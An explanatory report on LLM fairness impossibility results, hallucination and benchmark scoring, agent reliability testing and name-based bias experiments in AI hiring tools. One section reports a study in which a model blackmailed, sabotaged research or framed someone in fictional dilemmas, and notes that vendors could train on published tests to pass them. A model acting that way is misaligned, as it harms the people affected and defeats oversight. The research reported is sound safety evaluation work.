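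Some scholars have challenged the importance of the theorems. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites *The Possibility of Fairness*, which revisits the impossibility result in practice, and Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, which calls for moving from formal to substantive fairness. Neither argument depends on an error in the proofs. The dispute is about whether small violations matter and whether these metrics capture what people mean by fairness.

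### General-purpose models

The examples so far involve one task and one pool of applicants. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that a general-purpose LLM cannot be fair in this rigorous sense, even by a single nontrivial metric.

One reason they give is that developers cannot simply hide sensitive attributes. Ordinary text contains many clues to these attributes, and LLMs can infer an author's age, location and gender from it. Removing the clues would also damage the text. For example, in the sentence "Alice found the trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal", deleting her origin would also delete the reason the trip was easy.

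Another reason is that models have many uses. A lender may want a model to ignore gender, but a doctor may need it to take sex and pregnancy into account. Populations also vary, and Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and others that no nontrivial model can be fair across all the populations it might serve. In the hiring example, a cut-off that balances error rates for one employer's applicants may not balance them for another's.

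Fairness does not "compose", meaning that a system made of fair parts can be unfair. Suppose two filters each pass half of the men and half of the women who apply. If both filters pass the same men but opposite halves of the women, half of the men get through both and none of the women do. This can happen in any hiring tool that chains components together, so a provider has to test the whole chain.

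The word "impossibility" in the title is stronger than the argument. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically, that new frameworks might avoid the difficulties, and that they have not measured how far real systems could satisfy the metrics. They also see some promise in models that enforce fairness when instructed to, but warn that these models could reinforce their own blind spots.

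The best reply to this argument is that the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to systems with an intended purpose. The provider of a CV-screening tool doesn't have to show that the underlying LLM is fair in medicine or lending. It can choose a metric, collect data on the kind of applicants the tool will screen and measure the result, which is close to the context-specific testing that Anthis and colleagues recommend. Their argument is stronger as a warning against general claims that a model is "fair".

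### Why training produces falsehoods

The fairness theorems assume that tools make mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why LLMs make factual mistakes. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in *Nature*.

They begin with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and assume that the training text contains no errors at all. They then compare two tasks, generating statements and sorting statements into true and false. Any LLM can serve as a sorter: one simply counts a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. On a test set that is half true statements and half randomly chosen plausible falsehoods, the sorter misclassifies some share. The theorem is:

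error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The term δ measures miscalibration, here the difference between how often real text and the model's text are assigned a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|. If the sorter gets 10% of statements wrong and the other terms are small, at least about 20% of what the model generates is false.

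The main step in the proof uses the fact that a calibrated model produces statements it rates as improbable about as often as they occur in real text. Each of these statements has only a tiny probability, so the true ones are too few to make up that share, and the rest are false.

Birthdays are the standard example because no pattern connects a person to a date. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The birthdays that appear once are used to estimate how many are missing from the data altogether, and are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. This method goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about a fifth. The full theorem subtracts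 some corrections, which would reduce the 20% to about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model with 100 million training examples.

Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments largely support this relationship. It also fits the observation that models rarely get national capitals wrong, since these appear repeatedly in the training data. But the relationship doesn't account for every error. Models have often invented book and article references, even though most publications appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suspect that a neural network is a poor way to store titles.

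A hiring tool may face the same problem with unusual qualifications. Its model's training data mentions Oxford many times but may mention a small vocational college in Malta only once. If the model then makes a plausible but false claim about the college's standards, it harms applicants whose backgrounds are rare in the training data. This is an inference from the theorem, but it suggests that factual errors can affect some groups more than others.

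### How scoring rewards guesses

Later training can teach a model to admit ignorance, but developers also select models by benchmark scores. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, that answer may earn less than one containing factual errors. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

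Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect in two older models. OpenAI's o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, with 20.6% of questions right against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest.

The remedy is to charge for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the probability of being right is c, the expected score for answering is c − (1 − c)L, which is above zero only if c exceeds L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants answers only above a confidence threshold t should therefore set the penalty at:

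L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, which contradicts its own formula.) A model that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and it should abstain. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9.

With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would score −46 points per 100 questions on SimpleQA and o4-mini would score −210. This reverses their ranking, though a program that never answered would score higher than both. The comparison is a little unfair because neither model knew about a penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question.

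They tested the idea on four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. When the question included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they answered too readily even when the question included the penalty.

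The penalty rule also depends on how well a model can estimate its chances of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models can give wrong answers by repeating common human misconceptions as well as by guessing at random. If a model assigns a 99% probability to a false answer, no reasonable penalty will stop it from giving that answer.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

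Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable. Their lower bound applies to calibrated models, and the training that follows pretraining can break the calibration. They describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. An earlier paper by two of the researchers, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), also limits its claim to calibrated models. It defines facts unusually. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a "fact" is whatever the source of the training documents contains, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate by stating a truth that Wikipedia lacks.

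*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the much stronger claim, presented as a theorem, that every LLM a computer can run will hallucinate on some questions, whatever its design, training data or prompts. Proofs of this kind use a diagonal argument, which lists all the models and then defines the correct answers so that each model gets at least one question wrong. Xu and colleagues assume that every question has one fixed correct answer, so "I don't know" presumably counts as a failure. On that definition, the system with the database and the calculator hallucinates whenever it answers "I don't know".

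The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether abstaining counts as an error. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) treats programs that must answer every question separately from those that may abstain. In some areas of mathematics, no program can decide every yes-or-no question, so a program that must answer them all will get some wrong. A program that may abstain can avoid every error, but for a sufficiently rich formal theory it still cannot say yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, even if it abstains on all the others. This result applies to any program, so adding a search engine to an LLM does not remove the limit.

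These limits have little to do with hiring. Whether a CV lists a driving licence, for example, is a decidable question. A worst-case proof also doesn't show how often errors occur, since it would hold even if only one answer in a trillion were wrong. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the inevitability but deny that it explains the errors of practical LLMs. That seems right, and an employer whose tool invents a criminal record should not accept the vendor's defence that such errors are mathematically inevitable.

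### Contradictory demands and costly ones

A legislator can use these proofs to separate demands that no system can meet from those that cost something.

| Demand | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Equal PPV, FPR and FNR when base rates differ | Contradictory, unless the tool never selects an unqualified person |
| Calibrated scores and equal average scores when base rates differ | Contradictory, even for a perfect tool |
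| Equal FPR and FNR only | Possible, but selection is weaker evidence of merit in the group with the lower base rate |
| A correct answer to every question | Impossible in some areas of mathematics, and a matter of luck for facts that the system has no way to look up |
| No false answers, with abstention allowed | Possible, but the system may answer few questions |
| The same answer whenever the same case returns | Possible, since a system can store its first answer, though that answer may be wrong |

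The AI Act avoids the contradictions in this table because it does not choose a fairness metric. Technical standards could still introduce them, as could two authorities that each require a different metric. Choosing a metric is a political decision because it determines whether the errors harm qualified people whom the tool rejects, employers who interview the wrong people, or groups that get fewer interviews.

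Regulators must make a similar choice when they set accuracy rules. If they cap only the error rate, a provider can comply with a tool that hardly ever answers, but requiring only a high share of right answers rewards guessing. They should set both a maximum error rate and a minimum share of cases that the tool must decide. The penalty formula can help balance the two. For example, if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the tool should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The provider must then also count abstentions by group. A tool that sends most applicants with foreign degrees to an overworked recruiter may have equal error rates across groups on the cases it decides, while those applicants wait weeks longer for a decision.

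## Tests of robustness and consistency

The proofs don't show how often a particular model changes its answer or gets a fact wrong. Researchers measure this by testing the model on cases where they know how it should respond. Typically, they change a detail that should not affect the output and count how often the output changes anyway.

### How the tests work

Repetition is the simplest test, and the others depend on it. The tester submits the same input many times and records how much the outputs vary. In the earlier example of an LLM that rates a CV as "strong", "adequate" or "weak", two runs at a temperature of 1 agreed only about 51% of the time. If the tester rewords the instructions and 49% of the ratings change, the rewording has had no measurable effect, because about as many ratings change between identical runs.

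In a paraphrase test, the tester rewords the instructions or the case in several ways that are meant to be equivalent. Keeping the meaning constant is hard. Software that paraphrases text in bulk may turn "managed a team of five" into "worked in a team of five", and a good hiring tool should score those two applicants differently.

Other tests add an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby, or change the format from one column to two. Others translate the text, but a poor translation can lose information, so a fluent speaker has to check it before the tester attributes a different result to the model.

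To test the tool on unfamiliar data, the tester compares its accuracy on applicants like those its provider used in development with its accuracy on different applicants, such as nurses who trained in another country. She no longer expects the same answer, because the cases are different. A drop in accuracy is a failure, unless the tool recognises the unfamiliar cases and passes them to a person.

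To test long conversations, the tester asks the same question at the start and after dozens of exchanges, or objects to an answer without offering new information. For example, if a recruiter only replies "Are you sure?", the tool's score should not change.

A tool that gives everyone the same score would pass most of these tests, so testers also need to change something that matters and check that the output changes. If they delete a required driving licence from a CV, the score should fall. In medicine, they can remove the X-ray from a question that nobody could answer without it. If the model still confidently names a diagnosis, it must have relied on something else.

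### Fifteen models, five runs per task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these tests to agents, which are LLMs that use tools to work through a task in many steps. It covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since replaced.

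The agents worked on two sets of tasks. The first was the 165-task validation set of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, whose tasks involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The second came from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

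The researchers ran each task five times unchanged. They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the names and formats of the data the tools supplied. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

If an agent solves a task in a share p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is:

C = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five attempts at a task, or in none, scores 1. One or four successes give 0.36, and two or three give 0.04. The agent's overall consistency is the average of these scores across all tasks.

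Consistency and accuracy are only loosely related in these results. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, an online table of results from the same project, one agent has an accuracy of 34.7% and another 71.5%, but both have an outcome consistency of 0.70. By the formula, each agent had mixed results, succeeding in some runs and failing in others, on between 31% and 47% of the tasks. The share is 31% if all the mixed tasks split three to two, and 47% if they all split four to one.

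In Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent with 32.1% accuracy on the airline tasks had a higher consistency score (0.69) than one with 72.3% accuracy (0.58). Much of the weaker agent's consistency presumably came from tasks it failed every time. A buyer should therefore also ask what share of cases a system gets right on every run, since this measure reflects both accuracy and consistency.

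Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. Across models released over 24 months, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although accuracy improved a lot. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

The researchers deliberately left the number of tasks an agent solves out of the score, so these results don't show that users gained little from newer models. The set-up may also understate progress in consistency. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran those at the developer's defaults. Some of the variation in newer models may therefore come from random sampling, which the researchers had switched off for many of the older ones.

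Most agents coped well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format. Paraphrased instructions caused more trouble, and the effect varied considerably between models. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, because a broken tool seems a more serious obstacle than a reworded request. The newest models handled paraphrases only modestly better.

Their measure of robustness is the accuracy after a change divided by the accuracy before it, with a maximum of 1. This ratio can miss changes that matter to individuals. Suppose a hiring tool judges 80 of 100 applicants correctly and still judges 80 correctly after a rewording, but ten correct decisions have become wrong and ten wrong ones correct. The tool scores 1, although 20 people have received a different decision. Providers of high-risk systems should therefore count changed decisions as well as compare averages.

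Newer models are better calibrated, so an agent that reports 80% confidence succeeds closer to 80% of the time. But on GAIA they did not get better at reporting higher confidence on tasks they solved than on tasks they failed, and some of the latest models got worse. A hiring tool must make this distinction to send doubtful cases to a recruiter. If it is right about 70% of applicants and reports 70% confidence for every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but the recruiter cannot tell which files to check.

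The study did not cover deliberate attacks, which need separate tests because an attacker looks for the worst possible input rather than a typical one.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, with the same chance on every case and every run. The chance that it is right eight times running is:

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

An agent that has to get eight steps right would therefore complete the task in only about 43% of cases, if the steps are independent.

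Another system could also be right 90% of the time by always getting the same 90 cases out of 100 right and always failing on the other ten. It would be right eight times running on 90% of cases. Running each case once would not distinguish the two systems, but consistency is not always an advantage to the person concerned. If an applicant is wrongly rejected, the erratic system will probably judge her correctly when she applies again, while the stable one will reject her every time, at every employer that uses it in the same way.

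Five runs per task reveal only some of an agent's inconsistency. An agent that fails a task 10% of the time still has a 59% chance of passing all five runs and looking perfectly consistent. There are also only 26 airline tasks, so an agent that switches from always solving one of them to always failing it loses 3.8 percentage points of accuracy. Small differences between leading models on this test therefore mean little.

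Rare failures need much larger samples. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 runs, this is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A system that fails more than about 1% of the time has at least a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 runs. A tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but no more than that. In general, n runs without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n, so a claim of less than one failure in a thousand needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

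The runs have to be independent and come from the population the claim is about. Three hundred runs on one CV support a claim only about that CV. Thirty runs on each of ten CVs are not equivalent to one run on each of 300 applicants' CVs, since a fault that affects one applicant in fifty would probably not appear among the ten.

### Whether sensitivity to wording is real

Some of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from crude scoring. Many benchmarks grade answers with simple rules, for example by looking for the letter "B" in a particular place. When a question is reworded, the model may choose the same option but write it out instead of giving its letter, and the software then marks a correct answer as wrong.

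*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compares rule-based grading with grading by another LLM, which can recognise different phrasings of the same answer. One test measured how consistently four openly available models were ranked when the prompt changed. The correlation between rankings was 0.31 under rule-based grading and 0.92 with the LLM as judge, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The LLM's grades also agreed closely with those of human annotators. The paper concludes that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of how researchers score answers.

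Grading by fixed rules can mark correct answers as wrong, which is a serious objection to older studies that relied on it. The objection applies more to Rabanser and colleagues' results on GAIA than to their results on τ-bench. GAIA compares an agent's short final answer with a reference answer, so some apparent failures could be a matter of format. τ-bench mainly checks whether the airline's database ends up in the right state, so different wording does not turn a success into a failure. Rabanser and colleagues also compared results on the 26 sound airline tasks with results on the full set of 50. Removing the faulty tasks made the agents' confidence look much better justified, since the old answer key had marked some confident, correct solutions as wrong. It did not reliably improve consistency or robustness, so faulty grading explains little of the agents' weakness in those two areas.

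Four models can also keep the same ranking under every prompt while each changes its answers to many individual questions. An employer that has already bought a tool cares little about how the models rank, and a job applicant cares only about her own result.

The objection is even weaker for a tool that scores CVs. If a rewording changes a score from 8 to 6, the change is clear without any interpretation of the answer. The screening tool is an LLM acting as a judge, much like the graders that *Flaw or Artifact?* recommends. Researchers have started to test how sensitive such judges are to the wording of their own instructions, using the *JudgeSense* benchmark (2026). An LLM grader can therefore remove one source of error from a test but introduce another, so a careful tester will also reword the grader's instructions.

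### Current hallucination rates

Factual recall needs its own tests, because a model can give the same false answer to every paraphrase of a question. A firm that tests AI models regularly publishes results on one such test, AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health, law and business.

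The rate needs careful reading. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version, defines it as:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Correct answers don't enter the calculation, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of what the model writes is false.

In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. All these results are for the models' high or highest reasoning settings.

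The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From these scores and the published rates one can work out roughly what each model did with 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers among right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
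| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 has the highest hallucination rate of the four, but it gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5 and more right answers than any of the others. Its rate covers only the 21 questions it did not answer correctly, which are probably the hardest, while Argon's covers 52, many of them presumably easier. The rate measures how readily a model guesses instead of declining to answer, which a provider needs to know, but the last column better indicates how far a user can trust an answer.

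The best model depends on how serious a wrong answer is. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and Fable 5.2 leads with 67. With a three-point penalty, Fable 5.2, Carbon and Argon are nearly tied at about 42 to 44. With a nine-point penalty, Argon leads with about 29, and Fable 5.2 falls to about −29. A company that uses a model to suggest interview questions could reasonably choose a different model from a company that uses one to check whether a foreign nursing qualification exists.

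The rate also depends on the model's settings. On the results page of Artificial Analysis, Carbon has a rate of 4% at medium reasoning effort, compared with 11% at high effort. A provider that raises the effort to get more correct answers may also make the model guess more often. A low rate does not show that a model answers many questions correctly, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the page, at 8%.

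Older figures are not comparable because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the question set in October, removing questions that had become too easy and revising ambiguous or wrong ones. Most models score lower on the new version for that reason alone. Models have still improved a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly when the benchmark first appeared. Fable 5.2 now gives more than six right answers for every wrong one on a harder set.

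None of these rates applies to a CV-screening tool, because the questions test what a model learned in training, while most of the facts a screening tool needs are in the CV or the job description.

### Whether trained behaviour carries over

A paraphrase test stays close to the original case. People who deploy a model also need to know whether its trained behaviour holds in situations the training did not cover. Anthropic's researchers have studied this for *alignment training*, which aims to make a model act as its developer intends.

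In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. They tested it with fictional dilemmas in which it could advance a strong goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model did so in 22% of runs.

Training the model on about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas, in which an AI passed up the opportunity, reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material.

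The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations look quite different from the test, where the model itself has to act. Training on them still produced about the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the text. The resulting model also behaved better on a separate, broader assessment, where training on cases like the test had not reduced misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call training on cases like the test risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

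This matters to anyone who buys or certifies a system, because a vendor can train its product on the published test cases and pass without fixing the underlying fault. A provider should therefore keep some of its own test cases private, and these should differ from the published ones in more than wording.

One of the experiments was itself a perturbation test. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The scenarios were extreme, and newer models have had better training, so we can infer little from the size of the effect about a hiring tool today. But software firms routinely give a model a new name and personality in their products, and few would think this calls for new safety tests.

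Earlier training can also determine what a model learns later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave them the same final alignment training. The models could still end up with different values. Knowing which examples a developer used in alignment training is therefore not enough to predict how a model will behave in other situations.

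The problem persists in newer models. Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Together with the advice experiment, this suggests that good behaviour can carry over surprisingly far, but that developers cannot count on it without testing.

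### From a laboratory result to a hiring tool

A failed perturbation test is good evidence that a model has a particular weakness. If adding a second column to a document changes the score by more than the usual variation between runs, the layout has affected the result, even if the model's average accuracy is high. A provider can use such findings to compare models before choosing one.

The result may not hold for a product built on the model. Rabanser and colleagues used one set of surrounding software for each benchmark and warn that different software could produce a different pattern of failures. For example, a provider might convert every CV to plain text first, which would remove the sensitivity to columns. The provider therefore has to repeat the tests on the finished product, with the settings and instructions customers will use.

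Laboratory conditions also do not reflect how often a problem arises in practice. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 20% to see how agents would react, but an employer's applicant database will normally be far more dependable. GPT-4o's paraphrases may not resemble the instructions recruiters write, either.

Suppose a laboratory test shows that switching a CV to a two-column layout changes the tool's decision in 20% of cases. If 5% of applicants use that layout, the fault affects the result for 1% of all applicants, but if half use it, the fault affects 10%. Only the employer's records can show how many applicants use the layout. The provider has to repeat the test whenever it replaces the model, and the employer has to check the share of applicants again when it starts recruiting for a profession in which CVs look different.

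## Experiments on bias between groups

A robustness test becomes a counterfactual test for bias when it changes only the name on a CV, instead of its wording or layout. Economists used such tests on employers long before anyone used them on software.

### From letters to employers to prompts

In a correspondence study, researchers send invented applications to real employers, vary only a signal of group membership, and count the replies. Bertrand and Mullainathan did this in Boston and Chicago and reported in 2004 that applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by about two percentage points.

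Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied the later design with 14 LLMs in place of the employers. They took about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and made up four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but different names. Each model saw one applicant at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer them a phone interview.

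Only the pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. If b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant gets a "yes", c is the number in which only the Black-named applicant does, and n is the number of all pairs, then:

gap = (b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, b was 953, c was 443 and n was 24,024, which gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Because the model accepted 91% of all applicants, this gap means that it rejected Black-named applicants about a quarter more often than white-named ones.

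GPT-3.5 treated the two applicants differently in about 6% of pairs. Even with 100 pairs, the margin of error would be almost five percentage points either way, so a provider that tests only a few CVs will miss a gap of this size.

A model can give equally qualified applicants different answers even when there is no significant gap between groups. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b accepted only the white-named applicant in 1,382 pairs and only the Black-named one in 1,421, which is not a significant difference. But it gave the two applicants different answers in 12% of all pairs. Gao and colleagues ran each application only once, so it is unclear how much of this came from the names and how much from the random variation that remains even at a temperature of zero.

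### Results that point in different directions

The best-known early result comes from *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024). The study tested three models of a different kind, embedding models, which turn documents into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar they are. Wilson and Caliskan put names on 554 CVs, compared these with 571 job descriptions, and selected the most similar tenth of CVs for each job. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names did significantly better in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. White men did better than Black men in every test. These percentages count tests with a significant difference and do not measure the size of the gap.

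A year later, chat models produced the opposite result. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave the models a CV and an instruction not to discriminate, and found almost no gap in interview rates between groups. They then added details that an employer might include in its prompt, namely the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for the open model Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points. Across all the set-ups, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female applicants.

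Karvonen and Marks suspected the passages on diversity in Meta's description. They deleted them, and gaps of similar size remained.

The gaps in the larger study by Gao and colleagues are smaller but mostly in the same direction. A positive number in the table means that the model favoured white or male names.

| Model | Release | White minus Black, points | Male minus female, points |
|---|---|---|---|
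| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models, probably because developers changed their training after 2023. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on only one model from the earlier generation. GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the two designs are nearly the same, and Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference. A change in the set-up that triples the acceptance rate could easily affect a gap of one point.

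Women also did better in a Japanese experiment. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format, each under twelve male and twelve female names. The female versions scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10. They also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, although women hold about 11% of managerial posts in Japan.

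In two other studies from 2026, models favoured men. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 CVs without names for jobs in Singapore and added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. When 18 models scored these CVs, those with Chinese and Caucasian markers generally did best, and men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups.

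In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five older models estimate a salary for 2,484 CVs, each in twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%. Differences between ethnic groups varied much more from model to model.

### Why the studies disagree

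Differences between models cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because the same model can favour men in one study and women in another. GPT-3.5 favours men in the test by Gao and colleagues, but Hoffstedde and colleagues recount that an earlier benchmark, JobFair, found it biased against men in every industry tested. GPT-4o-mini accepts women more often in one study and estimates higher salaries for men in another.

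Keita and colleagues largely explain the second puzzle. Their versions differed in wording as well as name. The man might be a "technical lead" and the woman a "people manager", because people often describe men and women in such terms. In a follow-up with 300 CVs, the researchers separated the effects of name and wording by also swapping the wording between men and women. The table shows how much each raised the salary estimate when the model played an ordinary recruiter.

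| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-typical wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not significant) | +1.0% | +0.6% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% | +2.5% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% | +3.7% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% | +3.7% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the male advantage comes from the wording of the self-description, not the name. Whether that is bias is debatable. An employer may have good reason to pay a technical lead more than a people manager, but the work histories in these CVs were identical. A woman who describes herself modestly would get a lower estimate than a man who boasts about the same work.

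Names also differ in how common they are. In the main test by Wilson and Caliskan, white names were about five and a half times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, roughly in line with the US population. When the researchers chose equally common names instead, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. So part of what looked like a preference for white applicants may have been a preference for familiar names. Applicants with rare names would still be at a disadvantage, and in a country where minorities have rarer names, the effect on them would be much the same. But the distinction matters for the remedy, since a provider that trains a model to ignore race may not change how it responds to rare names.

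The format of the question can reverse a result even when the models and CVs stay the same. In the Singapore experiment, the models also compared each CV with a neutral version that had no languages or hobbies. Malay and Indian women ranked above men of their own group in these comparisons, but below them when the models scored CVs one by one. Karvonen and Marks also found that results changed with the instructions. The gap under Meta's description disappeared when they told the models to reason in writing before answering, but came back when they added that only the top 10% of candidates should get through.

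Most experiments compare two named applicants, but *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) uses CVs without names as the baseline. A Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower when the CV had either a male or a female name than when it had none, and a Claude model scored a qualified applicant higher. A test that compares only men with women could miss both effects.

Whether an LLM favours women or men depends on the prompt, the applicants' wording and the form of the output, and it may change when a customer adds a company description. A provider therefore can't adjust its tool based on a general finding that "LLMs favour women".

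### Credit, medicine and the wording of explanations

The evidence on lending starts with Tamkin and colleagues (2023), who tested short invented scenarios that included hiring and credit decisions and found that a plain instruction not to discriminate largely removed the bias. Karvonen and Marks then showed that this result was misleading for hiring, because such instructions fail when the prompt contains more context. They did not test lending, but a bank has no good reason to assume that its own prompts are safer.

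Older statistical models pose a different problem for lenders. Fuster and colleagues (2022), whom Gao and colleagues cite, showed that machine learning can predict credit risk more accurately while widening racial disparities, because some groups gain more than others from better prediction. A counterfactual test might not detect this, because it compares only borrowers who differ in race but are otherwise identical.

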